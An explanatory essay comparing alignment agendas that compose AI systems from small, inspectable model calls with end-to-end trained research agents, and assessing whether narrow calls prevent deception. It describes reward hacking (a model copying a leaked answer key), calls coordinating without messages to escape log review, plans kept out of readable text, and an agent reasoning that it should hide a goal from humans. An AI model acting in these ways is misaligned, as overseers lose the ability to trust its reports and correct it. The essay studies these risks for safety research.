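# Alignment agendas that build AI systems from many small, inspectable model calls

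## Model calls, scaffolds and end-to-end training

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. From 2018 onward, several groups in this field pursued the idea of building a capable system out of many small steps, each narrow enough for a person to read and check, rather than training one large system whose inner workings nobody can follow. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called its version factored cognition. The engineer Eric Drexler wrote first about AI services and later about open agencies, and the company Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation. From late 2024, companies such as OpenAI instead trained single models to carry out long tasks from beginning to end and scored them on the final result.

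Both approaches start from the same component, the language model. This is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that takes in text and produces text to follow it. A *model call* is one request to the model. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a person or a program copies it into the next input. Each input has a maximum length, the *context window*, so a model cannot take in a whole library in one call.

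A *scaffold* is the ordinary code around a model and the prompts (written instructions) that the code sends to it. The scaffold determines what information each call receives, what the call may do and how the outputs fit together.

### A literature review in ten calls

Ought gave a homely example in an essay of April 2022. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them, and the evidence lies scattered over many medical papers. Ought listed the steps such a person might take, from pinning down the question to summarising the studies that survive some basic checks. A programmer could turn that list into a fixed chain of ten model calls:

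- Call 1 rewrites the question precisely: which supplement, for whom, with what benefit in mind.
- Call 2 turns the precise question into search terms. Ordinary code then runs the search and keeps the first six papers.
- Calls 3 to 8 take one paper each and answer the same questions about it. Does it study the right question in similar people? Is it a randomised controlled trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials? Is its risk of bias acceptably low? The code throws out any paper that gets a "no".
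- Call 9 summarises the papers that remain.
- Call 10 compares the summary with those papers and flags any sentence they do not support.

The chain closely follows Ought's own list, with two exceptions. Call 10 has no counterpart in Ought's list, and when no study remains, Ought's reader loosens the question and searches again. The chain is a *composed system*, meaning that its ability comes from many separate calls or components joined by a scaffold that people designed. The programmer did the *decomposition* beforehand, splitting the review into subtasks that separate calls can do and a reader can judge one at a time.

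Someone who doubts the answer can open the record of call 5, see the one paper that went into it, and find that the model mistook an observational study for a trial. Call 5 had no access to the other five papers and no influence on the search. But the chain is rigid. If the decisive trial comes seventh in the search results, no call will receive it. If the paper in call 6 shows that the answer depends on whether the reader is anaemic, the code cannot return to call 1.

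### The same review by a trained agent

In February 2025 OpenAI released a product that does this kind of work without a chain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the user types a question and receives a report with citations 5 to 30 minutes later. The model searches, opens pages, runs small calculations and backtracks when a line of enquiry fails, and nobody sets the order of these steps in advance. Given the iron question, it might start with a broad search, find the point about anaemia in the third paper, and begin again with a narrower question.

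*Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an account of a similar agent from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, sets out the loop explicitly. At each step the model receives the current state, which at the start is the user's question and a description of the available tools. It produces some reasoning text and one action, either a tool call, such as a search, or a signal to stop. After a tool call, code called the context manager builds the next state from the old one, the reasoning and the tool's result, and the loop repeats. On average the agent took 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task.

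Like the ten-call chain, this agent makes many model calls and has a scaffold. Moonshot AI found that without memory management a research agent could overrun its context window within 10 rounds, while with code that kept important material and discarded the rest, a run could go past 50. The source of the plan, rather than the number of calls, therefore distinguishes the two designs. A person wrote the chain's plan into its scaffold, whereas the agent's model generates the plan from its trained weights.

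Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of this change, put the difference into two short formulas. Write π_θ for the model's policy, its rule for turning an input into an output, where θ stands for the weights. In what they call a pipeline-based system, the action is

a = f_pipeline(π_θ),

where f_pipeline is the handwritten logic that constrains and combines what the model produces. In a "model-native" system, π_agent ≡ π_θ: the agent's policy simply is the model's policy. The first formula describes a composed system, the second a *trained agent*, a model trained end to end to plan and act over many steps. The second is an idealisation, given the context manager in Moonshot AI's loop. According to Sang and colleagues, Google's first research agent still ran on a carefully engineered pipeline, and OpenAI's was the first of the other kind, so for a time people could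 use similar-looking products built on opposite principles.

### Training on the final result

To train a model by imitation, people must supply examples of the behaviour they want. For a research report, this would mean recording every search, page read and abandoned idea, which Sang and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive and often infeasible. Reinforcement learning does not need such records. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. This is called *end-to-end training* when the score depends on the result of a whole task and the adjustment reaches all the reasoning and tool use that led to that result.

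OpenAI's safety documentation for its deep research product describes how responses were scored during training. Some tasks had known correct answers, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A second model graded each response against the answer or the rubric.

Moonshot AI's algorithm credits step i of a correct T-step run with r × γ^(T−i), where r is the run's final reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, for example, the first step earns 63 percent of the full reward in a correct ten-step run but only 38 percent in a correct twenty-step run, so training favours shorter routes. The formula does not take into account what a step contained, so a careless step in a correct run earns as much as a careful one in the same position. This is *outcome supervision*, which means judging or training a system by its final results.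 The alternative, *process supervision*, judges each step by whether it is sound.

The score of Moonshot AI's agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 percent, almost entirely through end-to-end training.

Its characteristic failure is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training measure without doing what the designers wanted to measure. For example, a training task might ask how many randomised trials have tested a certain iron supplement, with 14 as the answer in the key. In one attempt, the model searches and reads carefully but misses one trial, answers 13 and receives no reward. In another, it finds a web page listing the training questions and answers, copies "14" and receives the full reward. The algorithm strengthens the second behaviour. After enough such cases, the model's score has risen because it is better at finding answer keys,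 but it is no better at reviewing literature.

The example is invented, but leaked answers are a real problem. When OpenAI tested deep research on GAIA, a public set of real-world questions, it found the correct answers widely available online and blocked several websites to keep the test fair. Open-ended tasks are also difficult because no answer key exists for the quality of an argument. Sang and colleagues list designing rewards for such tasks as an unsolved problem and warn that outcome-based training on the open web may reinforce false statements that correlate with success.

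### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for giving up the ten-call chain, even if outcome supervision invites this sort of failure, predates both research agents. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

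Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. The chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers first looked for edges and simple solid shapes, then abandoned both for neural networks that learn their own features. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from search and learning at larger scale. He attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation.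 Researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, but more becomes available in slightly longer than a typical project takes.

This argument applies easily to the ten-call chain, because its designer wrote down how a careful person reviews evidence and fixed it in code. A stronger model improves each call, but the chain is still limited to six papers and still can't return to call 1. More training can change how many papers an agent uses and whether it returns to an earlier step. Moonshot AI objects on practical grounds that handmade workflows depend on particular model versions and need frequent manual repair. In Sequoia Capital's February 2025 interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, OpenAI's team expected reinforcement learning to be a critical part of building the most powerful agents.

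Ought's 2022 essay acknowledged "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning" in vision and language, and warned that a composed system can lose its structure without anyone deciding to remove it. Engineers begin with a sensible decomposition, then adjust all the components together to raise one overall score. As the score rises, the components drift from their original roles until nobody can interpret them separately. Ought's example was MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that represents the position, another that predicts how it will change and a third that suggests moves. Training optimised these networks jointly for reward, so MuZero's model of the world need not describe the world in a way a person could read.

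Two things limit how far Sutton's lesson applies. First, his examples all involve tasks that can be scored quickly and fairly reliably, such as winning a game or transcribing a word. They provide little evidence about the tasks Ought cared most about, such as policy design and forecasts over decades, where results come late or never. Second, composed systems can also use more computation, by making more calls. Ought even expected them to choose their own decompositions eventually, since splitting a task is itself a task. That would answer much of Sutton's objection, but people would then no longer design the structure they hoped to inspect.

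### The programmes in order

The proposals came before the trained agents, some of them by several years.

- May 2018: Ought (2018) presented factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard reasoning can break down into small, mostly independent pieces. The early designs used people in place of models. Each person worked on one question in an isolated workspace, for perhaps 15 minutes, and could pass sub-questions on to others.
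- January 2019: Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented his alternative to the usual picture of a single superintelligent agent, and called it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". A long report followed the same year. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, treated general intelligence as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, with agents as just one class of product.
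- 2022: Ought published its essay on supervising processes in April. In September, as Ought's *Factored Cognition* records, it released a programming library for composing language model calls, so that models could now take the places of the people in the 2018 design.
- December 2022: the researcher who writes as davidad posted davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan to separate learning a model of the world, planning against that model, and acting. Formal proofs would check the plans. By March 2024 he regarded the draft as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI.
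- Early 2023: Drexler published an essay on the open agency, a model he had developed in 2022 and on which davidad's architecture drew. In it some systems generate plans, others criticise them and others carry out bounded tasks, while people keep the direction. The forum page LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* credits a single proposal to both men, but Drexler's scheme does not require davidad's proofs.
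- February 2023: Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called for bounded systems that reason in human-like, understandable steps.
- Late 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's o1, and then R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason at length before answering. For R1, outcome-based rewards were enough, with far less need for step-by-step supervision.
- 2025: OpenAI's deep research appeared in February and Moonshot AI's agent in June. In July OpenAI combined deep research with a system for operating websites, and Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* put the length of its tasks at up to an hour.
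- February 2026: *Kimi K2.5* (2026) addressed a cost of agents that run for hundreds of steps in sequence, namely that the waiting time grows with every step. Its remedy was to run sub-agents in parallel.

The last entry returns to decomposition, but a trained model now chooses the splits, and the aim is speed. Moonshot AI states in its *Kimi K2.5* announcement that the model creates and directs its sub-agents with no predefined workflow, and that this cuts running time by a factor of up to 4.5. In Ought's 2018 design, the tree of questions also grew during the run, but people chose every split, working in short, isolated workspaces that recorded each step.

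### The bet

The earlier programmes differed considerably in their details, but they shared the view that ability would come from combining the work of many limited workers. Ought illustrated this with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a hard question and 100 fast copies of themselves to help, each also limited to 15 minutes. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the second layer holds 10,000 workers. None of them thinks for longer than 15 minutes, but the whole group may be able to answer questions far beyond any one of them. *Factored Cognition*, from the open research collective EleutherAI, provided a small piece of supporting evidence by reporting that GPT-3, an early large language model, could use decomposition to do toy arithmetic tasks that it otherwise failed.

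Drexler likewise argued in his 2019 report that the best way to build broad capabilities is to compose well-focused ones. Conjecture wanted to compose simpler systems and minimize "Magic", its word for computation that works without anyone understanding why. Not every proposal required the parts to be weak. Drexler's open agency is divided by role, and arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles.

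This view of capability led to a view of safety. If a system's power comes from how its parts fit together, and people designed that arrangement, then people can examine each part and connection and judge what the whole system will do. This inference depends on composed systems being good enough for developers to choose them. Conjecture conceded that its route to general AI was slower, and compared it with Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, which needed a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than the later, simpler AlphaZero. Ought expected strong pressure to optimise components for overall scores, but thought this pressure would weaken as its own kind of system improved.

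## Why short, narrow calls were thought to be safe

The hope of judging a whole system by reading its parts rests on what a narrow call cannot do. "Narrow" covers six different properties here, and a system can have some of them without the others. Call 5 in the iron review, which checks a single paper, has all six:

- Little hidden computation: a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of arithmetic for each. A call that returns a few yes-or-no answers leaves little room for elaborate thinking outside the text.
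- No memory: only the output that the code keeps outlasts the call.
- Limited information: the call receives neither the other papers nor the name of the person who asked.
- Limited power to act: the call can return text. It can't send an email, run a program or start another call.
- Readable text between calls: the code passes on English sentences rather than the long lists of numbers that the network computes internally.
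- No joint optimisation: no training process has adjusted the ten calls together to improve the finished review.

If the programmer lets call 5 search the web, the call still has no memory, but it has more information and more power to act.

### The argument in four premises

Short, narrow calls were meant to rule out *deceptive alignment*, a worse danger than a wrong answer. Alignment researchers use the term for a system that behaves well while people are watching because it has an aim of its own to protect.

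Premise 1: One short call cannot plan a long deception. (Support: little hidden computation, no memory, limited information.)

Premise 2: People can read whatever passes from one call to another. (Support: readable text. The lack of memory matters too, since reading the messages settles little if calls can retain something else.)

Premise 3: Joining harmless parts creates no new hidden aim. (Support: limited information, which makes it harder for the parts to coordinate, and above all premise 4.)

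Premise 4: Nobody trains the parts together. (This is the absence of joint optimisation, restated.)

Conclusion: A system composed of such calls cannot carry out a long deception without leaving evidence that people can read.

Restricting what a call can do limits the damage when one of the premises fails, although it does not directly support any of them. It also closes a loophole in premise 2, because a call that can post to a website can leave messages outside the record.

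### A call that recognises its situation

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) give an unusually explicit defence of premise 1 in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They imagine a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed its own goals. When a program prompts it to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might return a plan that secretly serves those goals. They consider this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent or how that agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and no way to tell which answers would steer events. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so a long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory files, where people could find it.

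Both parts of this defence weaken as models improve. A single prompt can contain a lot of evidence about its origin. Call 10 of the iron review receives a summary, the papers behind it and an instruction to flag unsupported sentences. A very capable model could infer that another call wrote the summary and that its own answer affects what the user will see. A prompt that lists three failed attempts at a problem, with a criticism of each, suggests that the call is part of a loop. The model's training text may well include descriptions of popular scaffolds.

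The plan does not need to be stored either. If a model arrives at a plan in one call, it will probably arrive at the same plan in a later call with a similar prompt, without any communication between the two. The record would then contain the actions of each call but no plan.

Limited information still offers some protection. Suppose a deception requires ten calls to coordinate, and each independently recognises its situation with probability *p*. All ten succeed with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.1 percent when *p* is 0.5, 35 percent when it is 0.9 and 90 percent when it is 0.99. These figures are illustrative, and assuming independence probably overstates the protection, since copies of one model tend to succeed and fail together. But they suggest that the protection could disappear rather quickly as models get better at recognising their situation.

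Some harms don't require a long deception. A model can plant a flaw in security software within a single answer, and the call's inability to act doesn't prevent harm once somebody installs the software.

Premise 1 therefore depends on the model behind each call being fairly weak, which is not on the list of properties. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long worked on decomposition, made this explicit in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that if agents built from many calls work better, people will reach any given level of AI with weaker individual models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly suggest keeping GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as the reasoner and giving the agent longer memory, more speed and better ways to act. This gives up two of the six properties to avoid needing a stronger model. Drexler's open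 agency cannot rely on premise 1 in this way because it allows arbitrarily capable models in any role.

### Reading the messages

Premise 2 is literally true, because the scaffold can log every message, but drawing conclusions from the log is harder. One person can quickly check the ten outputs of the iron review, while a system that makes a million calls produces more text than any staff could read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect less capable AI systems to do much of this checking, in which case people must trust those systems.

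The effect of the words in a file also depends on the code that uses them. A scaffold could store the opposite of every task and reverse it on retrieval, so that the agent writes a poem when the file contains "do not write a poem". This case is harmless because anyone who reads the code can work out the translation, but it shows that the text alone isn't enough to tell what the agent will do. A private meaning in the model's weights would be much harder to find, and researchers still dispute how far they can trust a model's written reasoning.

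Finally, premise 2 covers only messages between calls. Two calls to the same model both start with everything the model has learned, so they may coordinate without sending each other anything.

### Harmless parts and the whole they form

This possibility is the main problem for premise 3. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses a similar possibility in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC is a non-profit that looks for mathematical ways to predict what neural networks will do. The researcher wants to break a frightening system into pieces "that can't conspire against you", and gives an example of how to fail. Someone could reason that a single neuron cannot be deceptive, examine the network one neuron at a time, find nothing wrong and declare the network safe. This method is useless because deception, like all cognition, "lives in how the components interact".

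He therefore asks for pieces that are harmless on their own and unable to coordinate. One way to achieve this is to require each piece to be simple and independent of the others. A neuron responds to a given input in a simple way, but it isn't independent, because its output is correlated with the outputs of other neurons.

A standard formula shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each of *n* calls pushes the final result off course by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the total error is

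σ × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

For 100 calls with uncorrelated errors, this comes to 10σ, because most of the errors cancel. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to about 33σ, and perfect correlation raises it to 100σ. Calls to one model share all their weights, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a safeguard in which an agent acts only if, say, ten instances of its model recommend the same plan. This has the same problem, because ten copies with the same flaw may well agree.

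ARC's example concerns parts inside one network, so applying it to separate calls is an analogy, and an imperfect one. Training adjusts all the neurons in a network together, and can therefore produce elaborate cooperation among them. Nobody has done this to the ten calls of the iron review. On the other hand, a neuron cannot work out what kind of system it belongs to, and a call to a strong model perhaps can. (Collusion between components is a particular concern for open agencies.)

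Joining parts without aims can also create an aim in a simpler sense. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville in 2023, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use it as their main example. Calls to the model GPT-3.5 scored the importance of a resident's memories, picked out the relevant ones and drafted a plan for the day. No single call had the aim of standing for office, but one resident, Sam Moore, woke up with that aim and spent the day asking for votes in a local election. Scaffolds of this kind are built to produce goal-directed behaviour. Premise 3 is plausible only because it is limited to hidden aims, and Sam's goal and plans were not hidden, since they were written as sentences in a file.

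### Training the parts separately

Premise 4 is the reason a composed system's aims might stay visible. If a chain of calls is trained on a score for the whole chain, training can change what the calls pass to one another, including in ways that no reader would notice. Training each call separately avoids this pressure. Christiano ties the risk of deceptive alignment directly to the complexity of the model optimised end to end, and expects the risk to fall as systems rely more on human-designed interfaces.

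The premise rules out less optimisation than it may seem to. All ten calls in the iron review use the same weights, produced by a single training process, so only the chain's joint result has not been trained on. A programmer can also optimise the whole chain without changing the weights, by trying 500 scaffolds on the same tasks and keeping the one that scores best, and may not know why it works.

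Still, the argument seems to depend on premise 4 more than on any other. This premise is the best available reply to the objection from interaction, and it gives some reason to expect that messages in English mean what they appear to mean. It is also the most fragile premise, because it depends on what developers choose to do, and from late 2024 leading companies increasingly chose otherwise.

### Goals in plain text

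A related argument does not rely on several of the six properties and depends mainly on readable text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a *language agent* as a system that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps its beliefs, desires, plans and observations as sentences in files. Such an agent has memory and may have considerable power to act, but they argue that it is easier to align than an agent that learns its goal through reinforcement learning, for three reasons.

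First, nobody has to express a language agent's goal as a formula. Researchers once tried to teach a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the brick over. A designer can instead tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one.

Goals learned in training can go wrong in new surroundings. For example, an agent trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce kept collecting keys even when there were many keys and few chests. A language model can work out that the extra keys are useless.

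Third, people can open the file and read what the agent is trying to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network producing the plans is still opaque, but point out that people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires even though human neurons are opaque too.

They translate this into an estimate of risk, starting from figures by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Given that somebody builds AI with general human-level ability, Carlsmith puts the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones at 0.4. He then assigns 0.65 to some systems meeting inputs that make them seek power, 0.4 to this growing until humanity permanently loses control, and 0.95 to that loss being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes the ones before it, and the product is about 10 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third figures by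 ten and halve the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percent.

Milder reductions, which halve the first and third figures and cut the second by a quarter, give a result of 1.9 percent. Both calculations are meant as illustrations, and the reductions include a guess about how widely developers will use language agents. Because the calculations assume the reductions, they give no independent reason to accept them.

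Seth Herd, who had spent some two decades studying how the brain controls its own thinking, reached a similar position at about the same time. His *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) described early programs such as AutoGPT, which put a language model in a loop and let it set its own subgoals. He expected developers to add better memory, self-monitoring and senses. Because these systems pursue goals and do much of their thinking in English, he argued, developers could write ethical goals in English too. The program running the model could then check plans against those goals and call in a person whenever a plan might violate them, change them or remove the system from human control. Herd acknowledged that such agents might bring dangerous AI sooner and that their core processing might move away from natural language.

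### Goals in the weights

An obvious objection is that a sentence in a file determines only part of what an agent does. If an instruction to organise a Valentine's Day party doesn't specify how much to spend, whether to exaggerate the guest list or what counts as a success, the answers come from the model, and so largely from its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a harder case, in which an agent mining the seabed from a submersible, out of contact with people, meets an unknown and intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede a real danger that the agent would carry on, but they doubt that a person would be more reliable, and they expect the agent's reasoning to remain readable.

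The weights also come from the kind of training that language agents were supposed to avoid. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples of badly specified rewards include language models trained on human approval, which adjust their answers to what they expect the user to think. They also cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions but also explained how to steal without getting caught. An agent built on either kind of model may inherit these tendencies whatever its goal file contains. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go too far when they write that language agents "bypass" the problem of specifying rewards, because the model's developer has already used a reward function, even though the agent's designer doesn't need to write one.

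Herd's later post, *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents*, describes having many competing goals as one barrier to aligning such systems. The sources of these goals include the human writing a model is first trained on, later fine-tuning, and the agent's own reasoning, which might lead it to conclude "I should hide this goal from the humans so they don't stop me". If the agent keeps learning, its interpretation of a goal can also change while the wording stays the same.

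Later research gives some support to this concern. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn that even a well-specified goal may gradually shift when an agent works for a long time without supervision, with only subtle effects on its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. The study examined both the moves and the internal representations of an agent that had to reach a target on a grid, which suggests that the goal file alone does not show what goal an agent is pursuing.

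The reply changes the risk estimate considerably. Suppose goals in the weights cancel the improvement in Carlsmith's first two figures, but people can still detect dangerous plans by reading them. The product is then 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 1 percent. If the model can also keep its plans out of the text, the estimate returns to 10 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a model with its own aims would have to write them down.

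### Safety-first agent architectures

Plain-text goals don't guarantee safety, but they may be better than goals learned in training. An agent's ability to pursue goals can come mainly from its scaffold, which stores a goal and prompts the model for plans, or mainly from training that rewards success at long tasks. People can stop a scaffolded system, read its goal and edit it, whereas they have to infer a trained goal from behaviour. A *safety-first* architecture, which puts oversight before performance, would therefore keep goals, memory and planning in the scaffold. Its developers could still fine-tune the model to be honest and accurate in single answers, but would avoid training it for success at long tasks. If they combined the two approaches, a model that had acquired aims in training might have a reason to write misleading entries in the files that people rely on.

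Christiano thought that, at a fixed level of capability, relying more on language model agents and less on larger models was safer. He was much less sure that speeding up work on such agents would help, and strongly discouraged anyone from doing so as a safety strategy. He tentatively guessed that the net effect would be positive, partly because neglected improvements pile up and then arrive all at once when investment rises. He estimated that advancing AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

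The safety argument covers only some dangers. A goal that its owner can easily edit is also easy for a criminal to edit. When Yum raised this kind of worry about misuse, Kirk-Giannini restated in reply that the argument concerns catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system.

Safety also depends on what developers choose to build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected customers and governments to prefer systems they could understand, and also thought language agents would be more capable than their rivals. But they acknowledged that these agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that investment would shift to reinforcement learning if it produced better agents. As a compromise, they suggested keeping planning in readable text and using reinforcement learning only inside modules for narrow tasks.

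## How end-to-end training eroded the short call

Leading developers trained models on whole tasks, including planning, instead of adopting the compromise that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested. The models learned to make many of the decisions that programmers used to write into scaffolds.

### One round of training

Take the training task from the iron example, which asks how many randomised trials have tested a certain supplement and has 14 as its answer. One round of training might go like this:

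1. The model attempts the task eight times with the same tools, say a search engine and a program that opens files. It chooses every step itself, and because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ.
2. A grader compares each final answer with the key. Two attempts end in 14 and score 1. The other six score 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each result. The successful attempts now stand at +0.75 and the failed ones at −0.25.
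4. The algorithm adjusts the weights. Every decision in a successful attempt becomes more likely in similar situations, and every decision in a failed attempt becomes less likely.

In symbols, the change in the weights θ is proportional to

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ).

Here Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, R̄ is the average score, aᵢₜ is the action at step t of attempt i, and sᵢₜ is the text in the model's context at that step. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. In this basic form, all the steps of an attempt share one score, though companies add refinements such as Moonshot AI's discount for long runs.

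A shared score is crude and works only through repetition. Suppose the model recounts its list of trials in both successful attempts and in one of the failed ones. Recounting then receives a total of 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25. A pointless search about dosage that appears in all eight attempts receives 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. Over thousands of tasks, useful habits grow stronger, while the effects of irrelevant ones mostly average out.

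Recounting is a form of error correction. In the ten-call chain, a programmer had to provide error correction by writing call 10 to check the summary. The trained agent recounts without anyone having programmed that step. It also decides for itself to sort the trials by year before opening any, and to hand half of the papers to another copy of itself. Planning and delegation were once written in code, which training could not change. When the model makes these choices in its own output, training shapes them along with everything else.

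Developers then have a reason to delete the remaining code, because a rule such as "keep the first six papers" lowers the system's score once the model would choose better papers without it.

All of this depends on step 2, the grading. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The shift from scaffold to weights has therefore probably gone furthest in software.

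### How long the tasks became

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs, which is typically several times longer than the agent's running time on tasks the agent completes.

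METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50 percent horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of four hours succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of one hour or less.

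In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

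She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, and by May METR was describing any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In June 2026 METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models of late 2026 have probably passed 16 hours on software tasks that a program can score, but it is hard to say by how much.

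ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since late 2025 has been above 30 minutes, where tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI systems.

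METR's choice of tasks matters for composed systems because it makes time horizons track progress on the kind of work that is hardest to do with short, isolated calls. METR excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

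### The properties of a narrow call, one by one

Little hidden computation. A model still does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token. The number of tokens between one human check and the next has grown enormously, however. Call 5 of the iron review might use 15,000 tokens, nearly all of them the paper it reads. For tests in early 2026, METR (2026) allowed Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run, more than 500 times as much, and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a task with a human time of 12 hours keeps it busy for more than two hours. The bills give another indication of scale. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. (How much of this computation people can follow depends on how far they can trust the model's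 chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning.)

Each call still retains nothing from earlier calls, but the loop around a trained agent copies earlier steps into the next input, and inputs can now hold many of them. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens in 2020, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million in 2024. Call 200 of a long run can therefore begin with a record of much of what came before. Agents also keep to-do lists for long tasks, and products such as ChatGPT store notes about a user between conversations. These notes are still text that people can open and read. But the programmer of the ten-call chain decided exactly what to keep from each call, and in a trained agent the model makes many of those decisions.

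The limit on what each call could see disappeared for the same reason. An agent that repairs software needs to search the whole code base, and the record of its own run contains plenty of evidence about its situation. Models have not always used that evidence well. METR found that GPT-5, running alone in an automated test, often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist, which METR's tester took as a sign of rather poor situational awareness. That observation covers one model from 2025 and gives little reassurance about its successors.

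Models have been given more power to act as their tasks have grown, because debugging a program requires running it. In one METR test that limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries in several runs through an automated script that didn't print the results. The mistake was harmless, but a model call that can only return text could not have made it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

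Limits on action are the easiest of these properties to restore, because ordinary code enforces permissions. A developer can give even a very capable trained agent read-only access to its files, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

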